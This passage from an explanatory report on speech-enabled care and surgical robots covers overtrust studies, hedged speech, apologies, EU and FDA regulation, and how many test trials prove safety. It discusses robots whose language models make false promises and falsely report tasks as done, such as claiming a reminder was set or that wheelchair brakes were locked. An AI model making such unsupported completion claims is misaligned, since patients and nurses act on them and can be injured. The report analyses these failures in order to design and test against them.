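The evidence for capability claims and promises is inside the software. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide point out that older, rule-based systems could easily handle medication reminders. The language model would pass the request to a scheduling program, which would store the reminder and return the time. The robot would then read out the stored entry ("reminder set for 2 p.m.") instead of a sentence the language model made up. If the program returned nothing, the robot would have to say it hadn't set a reminder.

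This works only if every promise goes through the scheduler. In open conversation, a language model can phrase a promise in countless ways, such as "don't worry, I'll keep an eye on the time". A filter could check for promises and claims of completion before the robot speaks, but it would have to recognise them in every language the residents use, and it would miss some. Limiting free conversation to harmless subjects would be safer, though less pleasant for a lonely resident.

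Testers can measure how many false promises get through by repeating the three Pepper tests and comparing each promise with the scheduler's log. They should also wait until the reminder is due, because a logged reminder is useless if the robot is charging in another room at that time.

A working scheduler wouldn't be enough to make the reminders safe. If the Pepper app had been able to do what it said it would, it would have reminded the user to take ibuprofen and torasemide together. The software should therefore check each medication reminder against the resident's prescriptions before storing it, and send any conflict to a nurse or pharmacist.

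## How patients and staff respond to a robot's words

If a robot wrongly says it has delivered a patient's tablets, the harm comes mainly when someone acts on the claim without checking it. Most experiments on how people respond to robots' words tested students, healthy older adults or paid online workers, not patients under treatment or clinicians at work. They help show which kinds of wording change people's behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how large the effects would be on a ward.

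### From a sentence to an action

In the earlier example, a care robot wrongly says that a wheelchair's brakes are locked. The woman in the chair takes this as a report about her own brakes, assumes the robot has some way of knowing, decides not to look, and stands up. Her trust is her confidence in what the robot said, while her reliance is the act of standing up without looking.

A person's trust in a robot is calibrated if their confidence in a claim it makes matches the share of such claims that are true. The delivery robot in the earlier example was right in 83% of its claims, so someone who is about 83% sure when it says "done" has calibrated trust, while someone who treats "done" as certain overtrusts it.

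Calibrated trust doesn't mean acting on 83% of the claims and checking the rest at random, which would miss most of the false ones. Whether to check depends on what a mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *H* the harm from acting on a false one and *C* the cost of looking, then looking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *H* > *C*.

If a robot is wrong about a cup one time in six and a missing cup delays the user by a minute, not checking loses about 10 seconds on average. Checking takes 15 seconds, so the user can reasonably skip it. A fall can break a hip, so a two-second look at the brakes is worthwhile even if 99.9% of the robot's claims that they are on are true. The same level of trust in a robot can therefore be sensible for one task and dangerous for another.

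Researchers usually measure reliance because they can observe it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) treats agreeing with a system's wrong answer as a sign of overreliance and disagreeing with a correct one as a sign of underreliance. An experiment has to count both, because a person who ignores everything a robot says never overrelies on it.

### Following a robot that had just failed

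The best-known demonstration of overtrust used a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided volunteers to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, according to *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), an account from the Georgia Tech Research Institute. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

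Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 people in the main comparison followed it, including the half who had just seen it perform poorly.

GTRI reports 42 volunteers in total, so the others presumably took part in variations of the experiment. In one variation, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down, yet people still followed its directions in the emergency. Volunteers began to doubt the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

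Thirteen people is a small group. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had failed, everyone in a group that size would still follow it about 5% of the time. Some of the volunteers, who were mostly students, may also have guessed that the fire was staged and done what they thought the experimenters wanted. But it's hard to explain the whole result that way, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that under time pressure the robot became an authority figure. If so, a patient who has learned not to trust a robot in everyday use might still obey it in an emergency.

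The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the team's conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". The team's own experiment suggests that indicating a malfunction minutes earlier may not be enough, so a faulty robot should also stop giving directions.

This robot communicated with lights, pointing arms and a sign on its side. GTRI doesn't mention any speech, so people can apparently overtrust a robot without hearing a fluent voice.

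### Does a human-like voice mislead people?

Speech may add to overtrust in robots because, like politeness and a human-like face, it can increase people's trust without making the robot more reliable. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites earlier findings that all three features tend to increase trust.

A talking robot can change people's minds. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 Swedish high-school students discuss eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with Furhat, a robot with a projected face. The robot argued for the correct answer on six statements and the wrong answer on two. It moved three quarters of the students away from the performance their ability predicted, upwards when it was right and downwards when it was wrong. No group read the same arguments on a screen, so the experiment can't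 show how much of this influence came from the robot's voice and face.

The speech researcher Roger Moore makes the most developed argument about voices in *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (2016). He starts from the "habitability gap". As a system accepts a wider range of sentences, it becomes easier to use, until users no longer know what they can and can't say and usability collapses. Moore argues that a natural human voice widens this gap because people take it as a sign of human-like understanding. He reasons that a spoken system is only as capable as its weakest component, so its voice should match that component, and "a speech-enabled robot should have a robot voice".

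Moore also claims that open conversation between people and machines may have a fundamental limit. People understand each other partly by assuming that the other person has a mind and experiences like their own, which a machine lacks. He looks for a solution in unequal partnerships that do work, such as adults talking to small children or people talking to dogs.

Studies of voice assistants partly support Moore. *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction* (2019) reports from earlier interviews that human-like design gives users inaccurate expectations. It adds that users adjust these expectations after some experience, so the problem might fade. Moore replies that the adjustment takes sustained use, while first encounters determine whether people keep using a system. First encounters are a more serious concern in care, because a patient who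 believes one false statement about the brakes may be injured before gaining that experience.

Experience with language models may not do much to protect people from a robot's false statements. In the circuit experiment, students who had used the models more often were more likely to follow the robot, particularly on the two easy questions where it was wrong. This is a correlation among 40 students, and those who already trusted such systems may have used them more.

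The evidence from older adults is also mixed. In *Between reality and delusion*, Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues (2025) had 34 Swedish-speaking older adults talk one-to-one with a Furhat robot running GPT-3.5. They chose a human-like robot because the language model sounded human, so the robot's appearance matched the system's best component rather than its worst. As Moore would have predicted, the robot interrupted people, answered slowly and made things up, and the participants became frustrated, confused and worried. But the study had no machine-like robot for comparison, and people would probably dislike interruptions in any voice. Both rounds of testing also used a language model from 2023 or earlier, so newer models may invent answers at a different rate.

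Moore wrote before language models could hold an open conversation. Language is now often a robot's strongest component, as it was for the four-legged robot described at the start, so his advice to match the weakest component may matter more today. But a robotic voice is a poor way to follow that advice. A patient who hears it might realize that the robot could misunderstand a sentence, but wouldn't learn that its gripper often drops wet cups. Moore concedes in *Whither the Priors for (Vocal) Interactivity?* (2022) that the theory can't yet supply the necessary design criteria.

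To test this directly, researchers could give two groups the same robot with the same error rate, using a human-like voice for one group and a mechanical voice for the other, and count how often people act on its false claims without checking them. Until someone does this in a care setting, limiting what the robot offers to do is the better-supported precaution. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, recommends deliberately shaping users' expectations, including by limiting the abilities a robot presents to them. The Pepper app's voice would have mattered much less if the app had been designed not to discuss reminders.

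### Warnings and words of comfort

Reducing patients' trust in a robot doesn't always make them safer. A patient who knows that an arm is about to touch them can hold still rather than being startled and perhaps jerking into its path. A spoken warning may be the only notice a blind person gets. Speech also helps people who can't read a screen from their bed or who find computers difficult. Underreliance can also cause harm. GTRI notes that people often stay in a building when the fire alarm sounds, which is why the researchers wanted a persuasive robot.

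The main experiment on when a robot should speak did not support the intuitive practice of speaking before touching someone. Chen, King and colleagues (2013), in *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, had a robot called Cody wipe the forearms of 56 students lying in a simulated hospital room, who didn't know in advance that it would touch them. The robot spoke to half of them before the touch and to the other half afterwards. It always made the same movement, but in each half it told some students that it was cleaning their arm and told the others, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well."

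Students who heard the robot speak before it reached out reported feeling more aroused, meaning alert or agitated. Only this difference remained statistically significant after Chen and colleagues corrected for comparing 11 measures, but results on nine of the 11 were less favorable with the warning. Skin sensors on 40 of the students suggest a possible explanation. Arousal rose at the robot's first action, whether it spoke or reached out. The reach took about seven seconds, so students who had heard nothing could still see it coming, whereas those who were warned heard a loud voice from a machine that had been silent until then.

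The students' comments suggest that warnings may still be useful. Fifteen students asked for some kind of warning, and 11 of them hadn't received one. Of the other four, three said the voice had startled them. A quieter voice, or a greeting before the arm starts to move, might warn people without startling them. A spoken warning could also help patients who can't see the arm coming because they are blind or facing away, even if it didn't help these students.

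Students responded less favourably to the comforting sentence than to the practical one. Ten of the 28 who heard the comforting sentence would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 who heard that it was cleaning their arm. Both groups gave almost the same average rating for how reassured they felt during the touch, 3.5 and 3.6 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, although one student reported feeling calmer afterwards. The students were healthy and had no need of comfort, so a frightened patient might react differently.

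But Cody had no sensor that could show whether someone was "doing well", so this was an unsupported reassurance like those described earlier. A nurse who says the same thing has usually looked at the patient. A robot can calm people with statements it has grounds for. For example, if it does stop when a patient pulls away, it can say "I'm going to wipe your arm, and I'll stop if you pull away".

Moore's robot voice might also be unpopular with patients. When asked how to make the interaction more comfortable, 21 students wanted to change Cody's voice, and nine of them wanted it to sound more human. Designers who follow users' preferences may create a voice that is pleasant but easier to overtrust.

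### "I'm not sure, but..."

Hesitant speech might correct the overtrust in robots that confident speech may cause. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this idea using medical questions and a fictional AI search engine. The 404 participants were paid online workers, not patients, and they read the answers on a screen instead of hearing them. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions and could look things up. The search engine was right on four of the questions. In two of the groups, the researchers added an expression of uncertainty to a random half of the answers.

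| What participants received | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers in the group without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| An answer hedged with "I'm not sure, but..." | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| An answer hedged with "It's not clear, but..." | 83.1% | 48.0% |

When the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging, people's accuracy roughly halved. Hedges recovered some of the loss, but people still did better on those questions without AI. Overall accuracy was 63.9% without hedges and 72.8% with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure"). Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect on overall accuracy that wasn't statistically significant.

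The benefit depended on how bad the search engine was. Because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, a hedge contained no information about whether the answer was right. It just made people more suspicious, which helps when half of the answers are wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, hedging everything changes accuracy by

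8.4 × (1 − *p*) − 3.0 × *p* points.

Hedging every statement makes listeners more accurate only if *p*, the share of the robot's statements that are right, is below about 0.74. If the robot is right 95% of the time, hedging everything would make them about 2.4 percentage points less accurate. This estimate is rough, because it comes from an exploratory analysis and people would probably respond differently to a system that is usually right. But it shows why a robot shouldn't add "I'm not sure" to everything it says.

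In the circuit experiment, Furhat's hesitation led some students away from correct answers. The researchers varied how certain the robot seemed on four questions where it was right. Students agreed with it 94.4% of the time when it sounded certain, 82.6% when it sounded neutral and 71.4% when it paused, spoke more slowly and said things like "I might be wrong". The experiment can't show whether hesitation protects people from false statements, because the team didn't vary certainty on the two questions where Furhat was wrong.

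Even a robot's ordinary speech may sound confident. Fifty-nine people who rated video clips of one robot gave its "neutral" delivery an average of 4.45 on a scale where 4 meant neutral. A cautious sentence in the usual cheerful synthetic voice may therefore sound more certain than its wording suggests.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate. It also cites an experiment in which people sensibly relied more on recommendations with high numerical confidence scores. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A care robot has the same problem if it sends an unclear camera image to a remote nurse, who can't lift the blanket and look as a nurse at the bedside could.

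A useful statement of uncertainty names something the listener can check. "I couldn't see the left brake, please look at it" is better than "the brakes are probably locked". *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that phrases like "likely" correspond only imperfectly to numerical probabilities, so two patients could understand the same sentence to mean quite different risks.

First-person wording also has a practical advantage. In Kim's study, 20.7% of participants who read "I'm not sure" attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who read the impersonal version. "I can't see the floor from here" suggests to a patient that somebody else could see it, whereas "it's unclear whether the floor is clear" may lead them to conclude that nobody could tell.

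A robot could also say less. If it announces every success, people stop paying attention to the announcements and can easily believe a false one. But if it said nothing, people would repeat their commands, as early users of the feeding arm did. A light could show that the robot is working, leaving speech for warnings, questions and results that someone needs to act on.

Robots can also convey uncertainty through movement. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* describes robots that hesitate or make a movement showing both what they are trying to do and why they can't. These movements would suit a noisy operating room or a deaf patient, but a blind patient wouldn't see them.

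### Apologies after a failure

A robot that drops a cup can apologise, explain the mistake, or both. Researchers are studying how to repair trust this way, and *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) covers the use of a robot's face and sounds. For a care robot, whether people should trust it again matters more than how to regain their trust.

A robot's apology alone gives no evidence about whether its next attempt will succeed. If a user has watched the robot deliver nine cups and drop one, its record is still nine out of ten after it says "I'm sorry". If the apology leads the user to act as though the record were perfect, the user trusts the robot more than its record justifies. This risk is plausible because, in the circuit experiment, the robot's manner alone changed agreement by 23 percentage points while its accuracy stayed the same. A sincere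 tone might have a similar effect after a failure, though that experiment didn't test apologies.

An explanation can be more useful. If a robot drops 30% of wet cups and 2% of dry ones (invented numbers), saying "I dropped the cup because it was wet" lets the user dry the next cup or ask a carer to bring it. The user's trust rises for dry cups and falls for wet ones, as it should. But the explanation, like a completion claim, should be based on measurements, here from the gripper. If they don't show a cause, "I dropped it and I don't know why" is the better answer, even if it makes the user less willing to try again.

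To test whether an apology restores deserved trust, researchers would have to continue the experiment after the apology. They could have the robot make some true and some false claims and count how many of each the participants accept. If the apology raises acceptance of both equally, it has only made people less careful. In the evacuation experiment, people followed the failed robot in an emergency without any apology, so trust may not need repairing at all.

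### When "done" replaces a look at the patient

Nurses know more than patients about what can go wrong, and they have a duty to check. But they are also busy, and when a robot reports that it has delivered the tablets, checking means walking to the room. A surgeon who hears "clip placed" is usually watching the video already, so checking takes almost no effort. The temptation to believe the robot without checking is therefore probably much stronger for nurses on a ward than for surgeons.

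Kim's experiment gives indirect evidence of how much less people can check when they are given an answer. Participants without the AI said they had used their own internet search for 92.9% of questions, compared with 19.1% for those who received plain AI answers. Part of this drop is harmless, because the AI's answers came with links to sources. But participants said they had based about two thirds of their answers on reading those sources, while they clicked on a link for only about a third. One said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

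Similarly, a nurse on a ward might check a robot's report of a delivery by reading the robot's own entry in the record, and honestly describe this as checking. These participants were lay people with no responsibility for a patient, so trained staff may do better. Still, the difference between reported and actual checks is a good reason to observe nurses instead of asking them.

Fewer checks can cancel out the benefit of a more reliable robot. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot fails on 10% of deliveries and a nurse checks 90% of them, so 1% of deliveries fail unnoticed. A new robot fails on only 5%, but its confident reports persuade the nurse to check only half of deliveries, so 2.5% now fail unnoticed. The effect on patients depends on both the failure rate and the share of deliveries left unchecked, but a hospital that measures only the robot's success rate would record an improvement.

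A nurse who brings tablets in person may notice that the patient is pale, confused or short of breath. A robot that reports only the delivery could delay the discovery that a patient is getting worse, even if it is reliable and its report is true. The robot should also say what remains for a person to do, for example "the tablets are on the table, and I haven't checked whether she took them".

A hospital could also keep bedside visits on a schedule that doesn't depend on the robot's reports. To find out whether staff still make them, it would need to count visits before the robot arrives and again several months later, when its reports are routine.

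## What must be shown before clinical or care use

How much evidence is needed to approve a robot for use on a ward or at home depends first on whether the law treats it as a medical device, which isn't always obvious for a robot that mainly talks.

### When a talking robot is a medical device

Whether a robot counts as a medical device depends more on the manufacturer's stated purpose than on how the machine works. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, defines a medical device as a product that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease or compensating for a disability. Intended use also matters under American law.

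| Robot | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-controlled camera arm for surgery | Medical device | Medical device |
| Feeding arm for people who can't use their hands | Medical device, probably in the lowest-risk class | Medical device, probably in the lowest-risk class |
| Companion robot that chats and plays games | Consumer product | Consumer product, and also machinery if it has powered moving parts |

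The camera arm is easier to classify than the feeding arm, which is a medical device because of who uses it. If the feeding arm were sold to serve snacks at trade fairs, it would be ordinary machinery.

Adding a function can turn the companion robot from a consumer product into a medical device. For example, the developer might have the software check each medication reminder against the resident's prescriptions, as suggested earlier. Assessing one patient's drugs is probably a medical purpose, so a developer who wants lighter rules has a reason to leave this safeguard out.

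The Pepper app's developer didn't offer medication reminders, but the robot told people that it did. European law takes a product's purpose from the manufacturer's labels, instructions and promotional statements, and it is unclear whether a sentence made up by a language model counts as one of these. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), forbids sales literature that contradicts the instructions on health and safety, but that rule doesn't mention the machine's own speech. Regulators should probably treat what a robot repeatedly tells its users as information from the manufacturer, because few care home residents will read the manual.

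### American guidance and European law

FDA's main document on AI in medical devices is a draft from January 2025. According to Al-Faruque's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025), the 67-page draft covers a product's whole life, including its user interface. Morrison Foerster (2025) says it sets out what manufacturers should submit for any device with at least one AI function, and how they should design, deploy and maintain the device. It was still a draft on 30 September 2025, according to BABL AI's *FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). FDA has placed the final version on the "B-list" of an agenda, along with guidance on human factors. Guidance of this kind only makes recommendations, even when final.

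European rules are binding, but several of them don't apply yet.

| Date | What happens in the EU |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The 2026 amendments to the AI Act enter into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2028 | Equivalent requirements for AI in machinery must apply by this date |

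The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those requirements and changed how they apply to different products. The Act will apply directly to medical devices, while the European Commission must write equivalent requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation.

AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if it is the device itself or a safety component, and the device needs an assessment by an outside body. The 2026 amendments exclude AI that serves only convenience or user assistance, but AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. A speech interface whose language model can move a spoon towards someone's face should therefore count as a safety component, even if the manufacturer describes it as user assistance.

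The second condition, that the device needs an outside assessment, is the more surprising one. Manufacturers of most devices in the lowest-risk class assess their own products. If a feeding arm belongs in that class, the high-risk rules would not cover its language model, even though the arm works a few centimetres from the user's eyes. A surgical robot that cuts tissue would need an outside assessment, so its language model would not be exempt on this ground.

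The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. A pending proposal, intended to reduce burdens on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025), would make the device rules the primary framework (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The AI Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to medical devices only if the Commission adopted a further act (Simmons & Simmons, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*). For now, manufacturers should plan for one combined assessment under the device rules and the AI Act, because Team-NB, an association of the bodies that carry out these assessments, expects one.

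The Machinery Regulation covers conversation most fully. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must respond to people appropriately, for example in words, and tell its operators what it is going to do and why. Spoken warnings must be in a language that users easily understand. If one control can trigger several actions, the machine must display the chosen action clearly and ask for confirmation where necessary. A microphone is an extreme example of such a control, and reading the chosen action back to the user is a natural way to meet the requirement.

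These rules cover the robot's plans but not its reports of what it has done. An arm that announces "I'm going to bring your cup" and then falsely announces "here it is" would satisfy the rule about planned actions. The Regulation also exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so many of the prototypes discussed earlier don't have to comply.

### What the standards require of a speech interface

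Manufacturers usually support their applications by following technical standards. Five of them matter most here.

| Standard | What the manufacturer must do | What it leaves open for speech |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (2019), risk management | Identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, reduce the risk and monitor it after sale | How to estimate the likelihood of a misunderstanding when users can say anything |
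| IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020), usability | Describe the users and settings, then test hazardous tasks with representative users | Which wordings to test, and how many |
| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015), software | Classify software by the harm it could cause, link requirements to tests and control versions | How to specify the correct response to an unforeseen sentence |
| IEC 80601-2-77 (2019, amended 2023), surgical robots | Guard against hazards such as unintended movement | How to judge a movement that follows from a misread instruction |
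| ISO 13482 (2014), personal care robots | Limit hazards from movement, contact and wrong autonomous decisions | Whether the robot's statements are true |

None of these editions sets an acceptable error rate for spoken instructions or specifies a method for testing an interface that accepts any sentence. They are still useful because most of their requirements apply to a speech interface just as they would to a keypad.

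ISO 14971 treats harm as the result of a sequence of events, and a manufacturer can estimate the probability of each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot brings the wrong cup once in 1,000 requests and that one wrong cup in 20 is hot enough to burn someone. One request in 20,000 then ends in a burn. Among 500 users who each ask for ten drinks a day, that comes to about 91 burns a year, even though each user would be burned only about once in five and a half years.

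The usability standard is harder to apply to speech, because it separates use errors, such as pressing the wrong button, from malfunctions, such as the right button triggering the wrong action. But if a user says "bring me that one" and the arm fetches hot tea, the user was vague and the software guessed badly. The usability team could blame the software and the software team could blame the user, so a manufacturer should make one team responsible for every misunderstanding.

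Usability tests are also small. FDA's human factors guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. A test of that size can show that people confuse "pause" with "stop", but it is far too small to measure how often a rare misunderstanding happens.

ISO 13482 comes closest to addressing the problem of a robot acting on a bad interpretation. It covers robots that aren't medical devices, and allows designers either to make wrong decisions rarer or to limit their consequences. Limiting the consequences is often better for speech. For example, a robot that can reach only cold drinks in plastic cups may misunderstand its user quite often without injuring anyone.

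### An assurance case for one cup of water

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a precise description of that use. For the wheelchair arm, the description might be "An adult who speaks clearly and sits upright asks for a cup of cold water from a fixed tray at home, with a carer within call." Each detail limits what the evidence has to cover. If "cold water" were changed to "a drink", the evidence would also have to cover hot tea. If the carer were removed, it would have to show that the arm is safe enough with nobody there to press the emergency stop.

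The case then divides "safe enough" into claims that people can test separately.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Hearing: the arm acts only on words that the user addresses to it | Recordings of many intended users at different times of day, with a television on and carers talking |
| Interpretation: the structured command matches the request | Users' own wordings, with wrong commands counted separately from needless questions |
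| Movement: the cup arrives upright and doesn't hit the user | Deliveries with different cups, lighting and head positions, measuring contact force and spills |
| Stopping: the arm stops in time, by voice and by button | Stops in every phase of the movement, with noise, with a full mouth and with the microphone unplugged |
| Reporting: the robot announces the drink only if it is there | Failed deliveries, including ones that testers cause on purpose |

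VoiceGuard's published tests cover parts of the first four claims, but none of them measured whether the robot reports its failures truthfully.

Testing the robot's reports for false claims of success requires failures. To show with 95% confidence that the robot falsely reports success after fewer than 5% of its failures, testers need 59 failures without a single false report. An arm that fails one delivery in five would produce 59 failures in about 295 attempts. An arm that fails one in 100 would need about 5,900, so better robots take longer to test this way. Testers can save time by causing failures deliberately, such as by removing the cup, hiding it from the camera or swapping it for an empty one. They should vary the failures they cause, since a robot that correctly reports dropping the cup may still not detect that a cup is empty.

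The case also needs an argument about how the claims depend on each other. Suppose the robot misinterprets one request in 100 and misses one spoken stop in 100. If the two faults were independent, they would coincide once in 10,000 requests. But both functions use the same microphone, so a loud television could cause both faults together, and the true figure could be much closer to one in 100. A stop button avoids this shared cause because it doesn't need the microphone.

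### How many successes are enough

Robot studies often report perfect scores from small tests. A simple calculation shows how much such a score proves. If a robot fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

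*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 (SRT-H's gallbladders) | 31% |
| 20 (VoiceGuard's stops) | 14% |
| 586 (HERMES's commands) | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

For larger tests, 3/*n* is a good approximation. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a robot that fails almost one operation in three. SRT-H may fail less often, but eight organs are too few to show that. If, for example, human surgeons caused a serious injury in 3 of every 1,000 operations, a team would need 998 operations without such an injury to show that its robot does better.

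Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 can be too high for a task that people repeat all day. Someone who asks for ten drinks a day makes 3,650 requests a year, so the arm would fail three or four times. That is excellent if the cup just stays on the tray, but the same failure rate would be worrying for a stop command, even though users will need to stop the arm much less often than they ask for a drink. A manufacturer should therefore base the number of trials for each claim on the harm a failure would cause.

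If one trial fails, testers need about 4,740 trials in total to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. They have to choose the number of trials and the rule for handling failures before they start. Otherwise a team can fix each fault, restart the count and stop at the first long run of successes.

### One speaker in one room

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent sample of real use. HERMES's 586 commands aren't, because they all came from one surgeon. If the recogniser handles that surgeon's voice well, it will probably handle the surgeon's next thousand commands too, but those results would be little evidence of how well it would understand a colleague with a different accent.

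Suppose a recogniser works perfectly for 95% of people and fails completely for the other 5%. A test with one randomly chosen speaker would produce a perfect score 95% of the time, whether that person gave 20 commands or 20,000. Testers need more speakers to detect the group for whom it fails. If the recogniser works for all of 59 randomly chosen speakers, they can be 95% confident that it fails completely for fewer than 5% of users.

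Most cases are less extreme, and statisticians handle them by working out how many independent trials a clustered test is worth. If each speaker gives *m* commands and ρ measures how similar one speaker's results are (from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results), they divide the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

Suppose 30 speakers each give 100 commands, all 3,000 commands succeed, and ρ = 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the test is equivalent to about 275 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The value of ρ here is made up for illustration. Testers can't estimate it from a test with no failures, so they would have to use other data or choose a cautious value.

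Results from the same room tend to be correlated too. VoiceGuard's deliveries depended on lighting and background, and a laboratory with one tray and one lamp tests only one combination. Results from developers are also correlated, because developers learn which phrases work and use them without noticing. A good test would recruit people who resemble the intended users, including people with dysarthria if the product is for them, and visit many homes for a short time each. Testing 100 requests in each of 30 homes would be more informative than testing 3,000 requests in a single home.

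### Sentences that nobody has tested

No test can include every way of asking for a drink, but the problem is smaller because the arm accepts only a limited set of structured commands. With four objects and three destinations, there are 12 possible deliveries. Testers can run all 12, including those no sensible user would request, and the designer can remove any that would be dangerous at the wrong moment.

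That leaves sentences that produce a valid but wrong command. Testers can estimate how often this happens from a sample of real requests. They can also estimate how complete the sample is, using a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The chance that the next request has a new wording is roughly the number of wordings that occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of requests. If users made 1,000 requests and 120 wordings occurred only once, the next request has about a 12% chance of being worded in a way the testers haven't seen.

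A high figure means that the test set still represents what people say poorly. Some unusual requests occur mainly in emergencies, and a few quiet weeks of recording will miss them. Testers should write these requests themselves, along with the ambiguous and harmful instructions discussed earlier, and report the results separately because nobody knows how common such requests are.

This approach doesn't work for a vision-language-action model that receives the user's own sentence, because there is no finite list of commands to test. Until there is a better way to test such a model, there is a stronger case for a design that limits what the user's sentence can change, as VoiceGuard does with its fixed task sentences.

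### When the language model changes

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If the language model runs on another company's servers, that company may change it without asking the robot's manufacturer, and the claims about interpretation and reporting then no longer describe the system in use. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide saw ChatGPT's answers about reminders change within days.

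In the United States, a manufacturer can get approval for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* notes that manufacturers can then avoid a new submission for each significant modification. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *FDA Guidance Eases Burden for AI-Enabled Medical Device Changes* (2025) lists surgical robots among the affected products.

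Such a plan suits a manufacturer that intends to retrain its own stop-word detector on more voices, but it works poorly for a remote language model because the manufacturer can't describe changes that another company hasn't announced. According to RAPS (2024), the final guidance added a section on version control, which is the first problem to solve for a remote model.

The 2026 amendments to European law require a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the manufacturer. A useful agreement would fix the model version, require notice before the supplier retires it and allow time for testing. A manufacturer that can't get those terms shouldn't use the model to control a robot arm.

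Two other European rules leave gaps. High-risk systems on the market before August 2028 generally need to meet the new requirements only after a significant change in their design. That is reasonable for a robot that stays the same, but it gives manufacturers an incentive to describe a new language model as a minor update. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification includes digital changes, but only those that require new guards, protective devices or measures for stability and strength. An update that doubled the number of tasks a care robot falsely reported as complete would make the robot more dangerous without requiring any of these measures.

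The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make that information easily available at all times. IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to record the version of any outside software they use. Identifying the software only as "the latest model" would satisfy neither requirement. Running the model on the hospital's own computers makes its version easy to control, although open-weight models have the weaker refusals described earlier.

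After an update, the manufacturer can limit the work of retesting by playing the same recordings to the old and new models and having people examine only the cases where the commands or replies differ. If the models differ on 40 of 3,000 requests, the review takes an afternoon. This comparison would miss mistakes that both models make, but the update did not introduce those. Delivery tests take longer, about 50 hours on a test rig for 2,995 deliveries at one minute each. The manufacturer should also add new recordings each time, because a model that developers keep adjusting to the same test will eventually do better on it than in use.

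### Recording enough without recording everything

If a robot arm brings scalding tea, investigators need to find out which step failed. They need the audio, the transcript, the structured command, the result of each check, the sensor readings, the spoken reply and the version of every model. The transcript can't replace the audio, because a misheard word looks like any other word in the text.

The Machinery Regulation requires part of this. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep a record of safety software versions for five years, and autonomous machines must be able to store data on safety-related decisions for one year. The second rule covers software that performs a safety function, which would include a stop-word detector, but it may not cover the language model that told a woman her wheelchair's brakes were locked. Both records exist only to demonstrate compliance when an authority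 asks, so the rules give an injured user no direct access to them.

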